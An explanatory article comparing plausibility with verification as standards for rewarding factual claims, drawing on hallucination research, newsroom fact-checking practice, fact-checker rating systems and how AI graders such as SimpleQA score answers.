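# Plausibility versus verification as the standard for rewarding factual claims

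## What is the difference between a plausible claim and a verified one?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce many statements of fact, such as dates, figures, names and legal requirements. Developers shape those statements partly by scoring them. They can reward a statement for plausibility, which means it sounds right to the grader (whatever assigns the score), or for passing verification, which means somebody compared it with evidence. The two standards often agree, because true statements tend to sound right, but they diverge on details that nobody could work out from general knowledge. Journalists faced this problem long before AI developers did, and they have their own labels for claims they cannot settle.

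### Claims, plausibility and support

A claim is a statement that is true or false whatever anyone thinks of it. Its plausibility is how likely it seems to a judge who has only the claim and general knowledge. To verify a claim, a person or program compares it with evidence other than the claim itself or the speaker's word. A source supports a claim when it gives good reason to believe the claim.

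"The town library lent 41,000 e-books in 2019" is an invented example of an unsourced claim. It gives no evidence a reader could check, such as an annual report or a named librarian. Such a claim could have come about in four ways.

| | True: the library lent 41,000 | False: the library lent some other number |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | The lending log shows 41,000 loans, and the log is right. | The annual report gives 41,000, but a clerk mistyped 14,000. |
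| **Unsupported** | A resident guesses 41,000 and happens to hit it. | A resident guesses 41,000; the real figure was 26,500. |

The sentence is the same in all four cells, so it is equally plausible in all four. The lucky guess is true but unsupported, and both cells on the right contain a plausible falsehood. The clerk's typing error shows that verification can fail too. Checking the claim against one document gives a good reason to believe it, but not certainty, and a second record, such as the e-book supplier's invoices, might expose the error.

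Verification connects the claim to the actual loans. If the library had lent 30,000 e-books, the log would very probably show 30,000, and anyone who checked it would notice that it didn't match the claimed 41,000. Someone who judged only whether the sentence sounded plausible would still have accepted 41,000.

That judge can still use the wording to screen out absurd claims. Libraries lend e-books, they did so in 2019, and 41,000 is a believable number for a sizeable town. The judge would reject 41 million or a date of 1919, but would accept 38,000 or 44,000. If any round thousand from 10,000 to 60,000 is acceptable, the judge would accept 51 versions of the sentence, and at most one of them is true.

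Fluent use of the right vocabulary is also weak evidence that a claim is true. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes collecting made-up answers by asking people questions they don't know the answer to and having them answer anyway. One answer about the Roth IRA, an American retirement account, included a flat 15% withdrawal tax and compulsory withdrawals at 65. Both rules were invented, but every term in the answer came from financial regulation. A tax adviser would catch the errors only because they know the actual rules.

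### How developers train a language model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a huge body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that really came next. It does this by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This loss has no term for whether the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the text comes with no true/false labels, only examples of fluent language.

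This stage produces a base model, which writes by choosing one likely next word after another. Given the opening "In 2019 the town library lent", it will tend to continue with a number of a sensible size, because numbers of that size follow such phrases in its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, place next-word prediction at the start of the path to false answers and label it "Optimizes plausibility, not correctness" in their diagram of that path. The label is a little too simple, because a model has to learn the fact to predict the word after "The capital of France is", and base models learn a great many facts this way when the text repeats them.

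Next, in post-training, the model answers questions or carries out tasks, a grader scores the results, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a person, but people are slow and a training run needs a very large number of scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore uses a second model, the reward model, to do the scoring. People compare answers and pick the ones they prefer, and developers use those choices to train the reward model to predict which answer people would prefer.

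A language-model judge needs no such special training. Developers give an ordinary language model the answer and written grading instructions, and it returns a score or a label. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used one of OpenAI's models this way to sort answers by the kind of misleading rhetoric in them. Its labels matched the majority view of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, although the raters agreed with one another only weakly. Neither a reward model nor a language-model judge has the library's lending log unless someone supplies it, and different kinds of grader get different amounts of evidence.

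### Why errors appear before any reward

A confabulation is a specific, plausible false statement produced where knowledge is missing. Base models confabulate before any grader has scored them, so graders that accept confabulations can't be the only cause.

Errors in the training text explain only some of this. In September 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a well-trained base model will make certain errors even if every sentence it learned from was true.

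Their proof connects writing with sorting. Picture a test in which half the items are valid statements of the kind found in the training text and the other half are random errors, and the task is to label each one. Any language model can sit this test: count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues then show that

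error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero because, when δ is large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the loss. The middle term is small when each question has many wrong answers and few right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. So a base model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will also write false ones.

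Whether a model can learn to tell true claims from plausible false ones depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns, and base models rarely misspell words, but birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI gives the example of an algorithm that can learn to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs but would fail to label each photo with the pet's birthday, no matter how advanced it became.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of the minimum error rate to expect from a base model. This result builds on Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose someone draws items from a large collection. Turing estimated the chance that the next item will be new as the share of draws so far that produced an item seen exactly once. Many one-off items suggest that many more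 have not turned up at all. In the example that Kalai and colleagues use, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The bound sets no meaningful minimum for country capitals, which appear repeatedly, and models rarely get them wrong. The 2026 version of the work mentions town meeting notes as a likely source of one-off facts, and a small library's lending total would be a similar case.

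"At least 20%" is an approximation. The full theorem also subtracts δ and two other terms, one that depends on the number of wrong answers available and one that shrinks as the training set grows. For birthdays, those two terms together lower the bound by about one percentage point with a billion training examples and by more than twelve points with a million.

The theorem also rests on assumptions:

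- The training text contains no errors. Real text does, which should make matters worse.
- Each correct answer is random and independent of the others, so that knowing one birthday is no help with the next.
- There is only one way to write each fact.
- The questions come from the same distribution as the training examples.

The bound is informative only if the model is also roughly calibrated. The library figure only partly fits the second assumption, because the 2018 total and the size of the town would help narrow the range for 2019, though they would hardly be enough to work out the figure of 41,000.

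Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship experimentally. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film facts (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year) and varied how many of the facts appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. False statements increased more slowly than single-appearance facts, and miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also increased. They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about those examples. This cut false output by up to 40% without a loss of accuracy. The bound therefore looks sound, but a developer willing to give up calibration has some room to reduce false output.

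Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find a simpler condition than calibration that makes the errors unavoidable. They call it innovation, the probability a model gives to statements absent from its training text. In their mathematical setting, a model that never innovates makes no errors, while one that does will, with high probability, produce falsehoods, and more training text alone does not prevent this. The result relies on the strong assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) restates Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary facts, which one has to observe, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. The assumption suits arbitrary facts such as lending totals, but not sums, where a model can get an answer right that it has never seen.

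None of this makes confabulation inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never confabulate if it looked up answers from a fixed set and otherwise output "I don't know". Whether training encourages a model to abstain in this way depends on how abstaining is scored. One-off facts also don't account for every confabulation. Books and articles are usually mentioned in several places, yet invented references have been a notorious problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because neural networks store such facts poorly compared with databases.

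### Confabulation, hallucination, lying and bullshit

Most AI papers call these errors hallucinations. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) object that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, and that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer the psychiatric term confabulation, which means giving false details without recognizing that they are false or intending to deceive.

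The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also chose "confabulation". Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines the term as confidently stated but erroneous or false content that may mislead users, including output that contradicts the user's prompt or the model's own earlier statements. A footnote says some commenters worried that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines. "Confabulation" seems at least partly open to the same objection. *Confabulation* (2024), a paper that favors the word, concedes that both "hallucination" and "confabulation" are analogies from psychiatry. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* places the likeness in outward behavior, because people and models both fill gaps coherently but do so through fundamentally different mechanisms.

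Researchers have not settled on one meaning of "confabulation" either. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar and colleagues (2024) use the word only for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may give the right protein variant on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the word for nearly the opposite, an answer that stays wrong however one runs the model. The broader sense, a plausible falsehood where knowledge is missing, includes cases of both kinds but excludes popular misconceptions that a model has learned from its training text.

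Lying is different because a liar must have a view about what is true. In *On Bullshit* (1986), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasts the liar with the bullshitter, who does not care whether a claim is true. A resident who knows that the library lent 26,500 e-books but says 41,000 is lying. Another resident, who has no idea but says 41,000 to seem well informed, is bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, even if the number turns out to be correct. Other philosophers dispute that indifference to truth is essential to bullshit, since an evasive speaker may take great care to say only true things. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be a perfect copy because its fault is in how it was made. A grader who sees only the finished sentence would have difficulty detecting that kind of fault.

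Applying Frankfurt's distinction to a machine requires some stand-in for belief. Liang and colleagues propose a Bullshit Index, equal to 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement being true and whether the model then asserts or denies it. An index near 1 means that the model's assertions bear little relation to its own estimates, which suggests indifference to the truth. An index near 0 means that they follow the estimates closely, either sincerely (*r* near +1) or in reverse, as a liar's would (*r* near −1). The "belief" here is only the probability on the first token of a multiple-choice answer, so the index compares one kind of output with another. A model can also have an index near 0 and still confabulate. If it assigns 90% to the 41,000 figure and asserts it, the claim is sincere by this measure but wrong if the figure in the lending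 log is 26,500.

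## How do newsrooms check a claim, and what do they call one they cannot settle?

Newsrooms check claims at two stages. Before publication, reporters and editors decide whether a claim is solid enough to print. After publication, specialist fact-checking organizations check claims that politicians, websites or social media users have spread, and most of these organizations rate each claim.

### Checking before publication

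Suppose a local reporter files a story with the sentence "The town library lent 41,000 e-books in 2019." An editor asks who said so. The reporter got the figure from a council member at a budget meeting, so the editor asks how the council member knows. The council member got it from the head librarian, who took it from the annual report, which does give 41,000.

These three apparent sources all go back to one typed number. A second source helps only if it could have differed from the first. The e-book supplier's invoices could have, because the supplier counted the loans separately for billing.

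The Associated Press (AP), in *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, tells its journalists to attribute any disputable fact that AP has not witnessed, gathered or confirmed itself, and to do so in the same sentence as the fact. AP uses material from an anonymous source only if the information is vital to the story and available no other way, the source is reliable and in a position to know, and a manager approves. It also routinely seeks more than one independent source. The BBC's Editorial Guidelines similarly ask journalists to gather information first-hand where they can, corroborate what others tell them, and attribute what they cannot corroborate.

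Editors also consider what a source stands to gain. Marketplace's *Standards of practice*, the guide of an American radio newsroom, gives less weight to an allegation from a rival who would benefit from seeing it reported. A council member fighting to save the library's budget also has a reason to favor a big number and not to check it closely.

The editor can now print the figure as fact, attribute it, hold the story until the invoices arrive, or cut the sentence. Attribution is the easiest option, but it changes the claim. "A council member said the library lent 41,000 e-books" is true if she said it, however many the library actually lent. The paper has verified only the quotation, but a hurried reader may think it verified the number.

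Some magazines employ checkers who check a story after the writer has finished it. John McPhee describes the checkers at The New Yorker in his essay *Checkpoints* (2009). The physicist John Wheeler had told him that during the Second World War a Japanese balloon bomb drifted across the Pacific and briefly shut down the reactor in Washington State that was making plutonium for the atomic bomb. Wheeler was McPhee's only source. The checker, Sara Lippincott, phoned one person after another until she reached the man who had managed the site during the war, and he confirmed the story. If she had failed to confirm it, the magazine would have cut the passage. Someone judging by plausibility alone might well have rejected the story, even though it was true.

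### Plausible stories that got through

The more common danger runs the other way. When a story sounds right, people see less need to make the phone call.

Der Spiegel, the German news magazine, has one of the largest checking departments in journalism. In December 2018 it disclosed that Claas Relotius, a prizewinning reporter on its staff, had invented people, quotations and whole scenes. An internal commission reported on the case in May 2019. The checkers had compared names, dates and places with archives and public records, but they generally took the reporter's word for what he had seen and what people had told him instead of contacting those people, so an invented conversation on a real street could pass. Juan Moreno, who shared a byline with Relotius on a story about an armed militia at the Mexican border, exposed him by finding men whom Relotius claimed to have interviewed and who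 said they had never met him. When Moreno first warned his superiors, they did not believe him.

In November 2014, Rolling Stone published *A Rape on Campus*, which described a gang rape at a University of Virginia fraternity based on the account of one student, whom it called Jackie. The magazine later asked Columbia University's journalism school to investigate, and the school published its report in April 2015. The reporter had not spoken to the three friends who met Jackie that night, but the article quoted them in words that came from Jackie, without telling readers. The friends contradicted important parts of the account when other journalists reached them after publication. The reporter had also asked the fraternity to comment on the allegations only in general terms, without the date and details it needed to answer them. The fraternity later said that it had held no social event that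 weekend. Calling the other witnesses and giving the accused a proper chance to reply are ordinary steps, and both were missing. Following AP's attribution rule would at least have shown readers how much of the article came from one person.

In August 2025 the trade publication Press Gazette reported that Wired, Business Insider and several other outlets had taken down articles by a freelancer using the name Margaux Blanchard. The editors suspected that AI had written them. Jacob Furedi, who edits the magazine Dispatch, had become suspicious when Blanchard pitched him a story about a former Colorado mining town that he could not find on any map. Wired had published a piece about couples who marry inside the video game Minecraft that quoted a wedding officiant nobody could trace. Wired admitted that the piece had skipped its usual fact-check and a senior editor's reading. Nobody had established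 that the writer or the people she quoted existed. Wired ran the text through two AI-writing detectors, and both classified it as probably human.

### How PolitiFact rates a claim

Fact-checking organizations start from a claim that is already public. PolitiFact, an American website, rates statements by politicians, pundits and other public figures. The Tampa Bay Times, a Florida newspaper, started it in 2007, and the nonprofit Poynter Institute now owns it.

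PolitiFact's staff cannot check everything. *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* lists how they choose: a statement has to contain a verifiable fact, and it should matter. They also ask whether it sounds wrong and whether a typical person would wonder if it was true. Plausibility therefore helps decide which claims they check, but not what they conclude. Few people would question a claim that a library lent 41,000 e-books, so a false but believable number like that has a good chance of never reaching a fact-checker.

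This also makes fact-checkers' output a poor sample of what politicians say. Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking* reports that FactCheck.org, another American organization, often drops a claim once it turns out to be true. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles ended in a rating of True or Mostly True, compared with 29% at Snopes. Snopes began with urban legends and investigates whatever its readers ask about most.

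Once PolitiFact has picked a claim, a reporter tries to contact the speaker. The reporter also looks up what other fact-checkers have found, searches databases, talks to experts and tries to get the original report or data. PolitiFact does not consider second-hand information sufficient, and it does not take a campaign's or an official's word for anything. Interviews are on the record, and each article lists its sources so that readers can decide whether they agree with the rating.

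The reporter then proposes a rating and agrees on it with an editor, who takes it to two more editors. According to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* (2019), a copy of the rules published by a North Carolina broadcaster, the rating needs the votes of two of the three editors. Nieman Lab's *Inside the Star Chamber* (2012) describes one such meeting. Jeff Duncan, a Republican congressman, had said that 83% of doctors had considered leaving the profession because of "ObamaCare". The reporter, Louis Jacobson, recommended a rating of False after doing five interviews and going through the survey data. Duncan's office had declined to speak to him.

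The editors went through four questions:

- Is the claim literally true?
- Is there another way to read it?
- Did the speaker prove it?
- How did PolitiFact rate similar claims in the past?

They answered no to the first three questions. For the fourth, they recalled an item from two years earlier about the commentator Glenn Beck, who had cited a similar poll. One editor wondered about the harsher rating, Pants on Fire. Jacobson thought Duncan's staff had copied the figure from news sites without reading the poll's fine print, which he considered ordinary sloppiness, and they settled on False.

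Such meetings usually last ten to fifteen minutes, according to Ballotpedia, which cites Lucas Graves, a researcher who sat in on 25 of them. The editors normally agree unanimously, though some arguments have lasted hours, and PolitiFact once had to replace a panelist who could not decide. Snopes has a less formal process. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, one staff member researches and drafts the article, again starting with the source of the claim where possible, and at least one editor reviews it.

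### The burden of proof

PolitiFact's third question is whether the speaker proved the claim, which matters a great deal when a claim has no source. Bill Adair, the site's founder, writes in *Principles of PolitiFact* (2013) that people who make factual claims should be able to provide evidence for them. His staff will try to verify a statement themselves, but the burden of proof is on the speaker.

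The best-known test of the rule came in 2012. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said someone had told him that Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president, had paid no taxes for ten years. Outsiders could not confirm or refute this without Romney's tax returns or Reid's informant. Nieman Lab reports that PolitiFact gave Reid its lowest rating, Pants on Fire, because he had no evidence. Critics objected that a person could now receive that rating for saying something true.

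The critics had a point about the wording. PolitiFact defines False as "not accurate" and Pants on Fire as both inaccurate and ridiculous. A lack of evidence doesn't show that a statement is inaccurate, yet a strict burden-of-proof rule puts the resident's lucky guess of 41,000 in the same class as the false claims. A reader who sees only the rating will think somebody found evidence against the claim.

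There is also a good case for PolitiFact's rule. The speaker chose to make the claim and is usually best placed to say where it came from. If charges that nobody can check carried no penalty, politicians would have good reason to make them. Under the rule, a speaker who wants to avoid a bad rating must have evidence or keep quiet. AI developers might want the same incentive for a model that makes claims without a source.

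PolitiFact considered a separate rating, "Unsubstantiated", but Adair told Nieman Lab that they decided against it for fear of "rating many, many things" that way. This is an odd reason to reject a label, since it suggests the label would often have been correct. It makes more sense as a worry about readers, who come to a fact-checker for an answer.

PolitiFact judges a statement by the information available when the speaker made it. If nobody could support a claim in August but evidence in December showed it was right, PolitiFact would still treat the August statement as unsupported.

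### Labels for claims that nobody can settle

Other organizations have a label for such cases. Snopes' *Unproven* page applies the label to claims that its staff could not judge true or false after examining the evidence. *Fact Check*, the rating guide of the local news site Voice of San Diego, includes "Unfounded". The Washington Post's Fact Checker, which Glenn Kessler wrote from 2011 to 2025, used a symbol. The information about the Post and FactCheck.org comes from a Ballotpedia comparison from the 2010s.

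| Organization | Ratings | What happens to a claim it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | True: accurate, with nothing significant missing. Mostly True: accurate but needs clarification. Half True: partly accurate but lacks important details or context. Mostly False: some truth, but ignores critical facts. False: not accurate. Pants on Fire: not accurate, and ridiculous. | No label. The burden of proof is on the speaker. |
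| Snopes | Five steps from True to False, plus special labels such as Miscaptioned and Outdated | Unproven: the evidence is "inconclusive or self-contradictory" |
| Voice of San Diego | True, Mostly True, A Stretch, Unfounded, Misleading, False, Huckster Propaganda | Unfounded: "insufficient evidence to back up this statement" |
| Washington Post Fact Checker | One to four Pinocchios; a Geppetto check mark for true claims | A scales-of-justice symbol in place of Pinocchios |
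| FactCheck.org | None | The article explains what is and is not known. |

Suppose the library has lost its records for 2019, the supplier has gone out of business, and the council member cannot remember where she got 41,000. Four newsrooms could do the same research, find no evidence, and still treat her claim differently. PolitiFact could rate it False, since she has not met the burden of proof. Snopes would call it Unproven, and Voice of San Diego would call it Unfounded. FactCheck.org would give it no rating and might not write about it.

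After the rapper DMX had a heart attack in April 2021, a rumor spread that he had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before. Snopes rated it Unproven on April 9. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it False and mentioned Snopes's rating. Lee and colleagues found 13 pairs of ratings with this same split and attributed the differences to timing. Timing may well explain some of them, because new evidence can emerge between one rating and the next. But PolitiFact has no "unproven" rating, so some of the pairs might have differed even if both organizations had published on the same day.

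Snopes uses the label "Unproven" for several kinds of claim. Examples include a saying about fooling people that may or may not be Mark Twain's, a prediction about whether police would handcuff Donald Trump at his arraignment, and the constitutional question of whether Barack Obama could serve as vice president. The evidence for the Twain quotation may be lost for good. The handcuff question was settled within days, at the arraignment, and a court would have to settle the vice-presidential one. Propaganda Critic's *Debunking Rumors With Snopes* reproduces an older definition of the label that was closer to a plain statement about missing evidence. It covered claims that had too little evidence to be established as true but that nobody could definitively prove false.

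Newsrooms also have to keep labels for unsettled claims up to date. When Voice of San Diego introduced "Unfounded" for statements that evidence could neither confirm nor disprove, its journalists soon had to ask what to do when evidence turned up.

FactCheck.org avoids these problems by using no scale. Its former director Brooks Jackson argued that some statements are clearly true and some provably false, but that there is no agreed way to measure how false the ones in between are. Ballotpedia quotes his example, in which a senator said that a majority of Americans were conservative. In the poll, only 40% called themselves conservative, while 35% chose moderate and 21% liberal. PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly True and later Half True. Jackson would have called it false, but he said the senator would have been right to call conservatives the largest of the three groups.

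That sentence tells the reader more than either rating, but it is longer, and people share ratings. Poynter (2017) reports that most fact-checkers use ratings, and quotes PolitiFact's editor Angie Holan comparing them to the stars in a film review, which draw readers into the longer piece. Eleven years after PolitiFact launched, Adair wrote in *Beyond the Truth-O-Meter* that the ratings still worked for many readers but that it was time to find other ways to present conclusions.

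### How often fact-checkers agree

If ratings reflect the evidence, two organizations that check the same claim should rate it similarly. Studies of whether they do have reached very different conclusions, mostly because they measure agreement differently.

Chloe Lim, then a doctoral student at Stanford, compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. The abstract of her 2017 draft, which Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) reprinted, gave a Cohen's κ of 0.52 and called this much too low for social science. Cohen's κ measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

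κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When most claims get the same rating, correcting for chance can make κ much lower than the raw rate of agreement. Suppose two checkers each rate 80% of claims false and 20% true. If they assigned those ratings at random, they would agree on 68% of claims (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 85%, κ is (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53.

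The draft also said that 14 of 70 shared statements had received completely opposite ratings, and some news sites concluded that fact-checkers were bad at their jobs. Poynter checked the table and found no such pair. Lim had converted both scales to five steps and then split them in half, so neighboring ratings on either side of the split counted as opposites. For example, a Half True from PolitiFact and Three Pinocchios from the Post was counted as a contradiction. Poynter was not neutral, since it owned the newspaper that ran PolitiFact, but anyone can check its objection against the table.

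Lim's published version, *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), was milder. It compared 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact with 325 from the Post and found only 77 statements that both had rated. The two gave the same rating to 49 of them and similar ratings to another 22. They agreed much more often on obvious truths and outright falsehoods than on statements in the middle of the scale, around Half True and Mostly False.

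Lee and colleagues had far more material, over 22,000 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact between January 2016 and August 2022. A program compared the wording of claims and found 749 Snopes claims with a match at PolitiFact. The ratings were identical in 521 pairs (69.6%). The researchers then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

| Reason for the different ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|
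| Snopes has finer or special categories | 98 |
| The two articles focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were similar but differed in a key detail | 57 |
| Unproven at Snopes, False at PolitiFact | 13 |
| Real contradiction | 1 |

The two sites contradicted each other only once, over a 2014 column by Ben Carson, who later joined Trump's cabinet. Carson wrote that anyone involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship, and the sites disagreed about whether "anyone" meant immigrants.

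The researchers arrived at one contradiction in 749 by explaining away the other differences after seeing them. Some of the explanations are clearly right. The 57 pairs with a different key detail were never the same claim, and without them identical ratings rise to about 75%. The 59 differences in focus are harder to set aside, because deciding which facts matter is part of rating a claim. For instance, both sites agreed that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21% pay raise in 2022, but Snopes rated the claim False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because office budgets had gone up.

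*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how PolitiFact and the Washington Post rated statements that Trump made as president. PolitiFact had rated 513 of them Half True or worse, and 77% of these also appeared in the Post's database of false and misleading claims. Of the 64 statements that PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True, only one was in that database. The two organizations agreed less on how bad a statement was, with a correlation of 0.45 between their ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. They agreed almost completely on the Pants on Fire cases, but the Post's Pinocchio ratings for Half True statements were more or less random. The comparison of true against false is a less strict test than it looks, because the Post's database left out statements that it judged true, so a missing statement could be one that the Post judged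 true or one that it never checked.

Agreement was lower when researchers hired fact-checkers to rate whole news articles. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), three professionals gave the same rating to 49.3% of articles, two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. This may be partly because an article makes many claims at once. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023) needed verdicts on articles less than a day or two old, before any organization had published a check, so it used the most common answer from six hired fact-checkers. This is a sensible way to get a verdict quickly, but it means that such a study treats the result of a vote as the truth about an article.

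### Is fact-checking sound in principle?

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler criticized the whole practice of fact-checking. They argued that fact-checkers treat political disputes as though facts could settle them. In their view, fact-checkers choose statements without a sampling rule, split or merge claims as they see fit, and rate claims about causes or the future that no available fact can settle.

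Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015). One of her main arguments was that fact-checkers reach consistent verdicts, which would be unlikely if their methods were arbitrary. Her evidence came from political advertisements, and Poynter notes that her comparison treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same.

Both sides can find support in the later numbers. Organizations that check the same concrete claim rarely reach opposite verdicts, as Amazeen said. Her critics have a stronger case when a claim is about causes. In 2012 President Obama said that businesses had created more than three million jobs in 22 months. The number was right, but PolitiFact rated the statement Half True because a president deserves only limited credit for jobs, then raised it to Mostly True after complaints. Nieman Lab records the argument that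 followed over whether Obama had claimed any credit at all, which employment records could not have settled.

Agreement between fact-checkers is also weaker evidence than it seems if they read one another's work, because the second may have followed the first. PolitiFact's reporters begin by looking up what other fact-checkers have found, and its DMX article cited the one at Snopes. This is good reporting practice, but it makes the second verdict less independent, much as the librarian's figure could not confirm the annual report it came from.

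A better test is to check the claims again from scratch. Markowitz and colleagues did this for ten of the Trump statements. The four researchers worked separately and could not use published fact-checks. All four agreed on eight statements. On each of the other two, three reached a verdict, while the fourth thought the statement was false but the evidence was too ambiguous to say so. Their results matched the published ratings, but the sample was very small and included only statements that two organizations had already managed to settle.

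## What do AI graders check when they score a factual claim?

Most AI graders cannot look for evidence, as a newsroom fact-checker could by phoning a library. They have to score an answer from the text a developer supplies. Two graders built on the same model can therefore give the same claim about a library loan different scores if only one of them received the library's lending log.

### What each grader receives

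Suppose a model has answered a question with "The town library lent 41,000 e-books in 2019", and the lending log gives 26,500.

| Grader | What it receives | What it probably does with 41,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater | Question, answer and a few minutes | Accepts it, unless the rater looks it up and finds the log |
| Reward model | Question and answer | Scores it by how much it resembles answers that people preferred |
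| Reference-free judge | Question, answer and grading instructions | Accepts it as a believable number |
| Judge with a reference answer | The same, plus "26,500" | Marks it wrong |
| Judge with a source document | The same, but with a document in place of the reference | Marks it wrong if the document is the log |
| Judge that searches | Question, answer and a search engine | Depends on what is online |

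A reward model or a reference-free judge can only assess plausibility here, unless it learned the figure in training. Human raters could do better, but they have little time. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told the crowdworkers who looked for errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and paid them 60 pence for each pair of answers. Median pay across the experiments was a little over £13 an hour, so 60 pence covered less than three minutes to read both answers and check them for seven kinds of error.

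When the judge has a reference answer, the test's author has already looked up the total, and the judge only has to check whether two figures match. This takes little work, but any mistake in the reference leads to mistakes in scoring. If the author had copied 41,000 from a misprinted annual report, the judge would pass 41,000 and fail a model that gave the true figure.

A judge with a source document must find the relevant line and decide whether it supports the claim. A judge that searches must first find the document. A small library's lending log is unlikely to be online, so the search may turn up only a news story quoting a council member's figure of 41,000. Some graders split a long answer into single claims first, but they still need evidence for each one.

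### SimpleQA's three grades

SimpleQA is a widely used test of short factual answers. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. Each question is meant to have one indisputable answer that will not change.

One person wrote each question and its answer and linked to a web page that supported the answer. A second person answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched. They also required sources from at least two different websites, though one website may have copied the other. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the questions.

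A language model then compares each new answer with the reference and gives one of three grades:

- **Correct:** the answer fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it.
- **Incorrect:** the answer contradicts the reference in any way, even with a hedge.
- **Not attempted:** the answer does not fully give the reference answer, but nothing in it contradicts the reference.

If the reference answer is 26,500, "I'm not sure, but I think it was 26,500" counts as correct, and the same sentence with 41,000 counts as incorrect. "I don't know" and "more than 20,000" both count as not attempted, because neither gives nor contradicts the figure. The grading instructions require numbers to match to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference answer is "120k", 115,000 passes and 113,000 fails.

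The grader seems reliable on such short answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 of its decisions and disagreed with two. They estimated that around 3% of the questions or their reference answers were faulty, based on a third person's answers to 1,000 of the questions. Some of the faulty questions had more than one right answer, and reputable sources disagreed on others. For instance, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

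Later tests kept the basic method. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cut the set to 1,000 cleaner questions, partly because some of the original reference answers were wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), in its test of what models remember, accepts only answers that Wikipedia explicitly supports. *Cortex* (October 2026) still uses the three grades and counts an answer as not attempted if it is too vague to make a factual claim.

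### No grade for "unproven"

"Not attempted" differs from Snopes's "Unproven" because it describes the answer rather than the evidence. A model that confidently states a figure nobody can check has still attempted the question.

| What the evidence shows | Newsroom label | SimpleQA grade | Judge asked whether a document supports the claim | Grader with the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is right | True | Correct | Supported | Depends on how it looks |
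| The claim is wrong | False | Incorrect | Not supported | Depends on how it looks |
| Part is right and part is wrong | Half True, Mostly False and similar | Incorrect | Usually not supported | Depends on how it looks |
| Nobody can tell | Unproven (Snopes), Unfounded (Voice of San Diego), possibly False (PolitiFact) | None | Not supported | Depends on how it looks |
| The speaker made no claim | No rating | Not attempted | Nothing to check | Often a low score |

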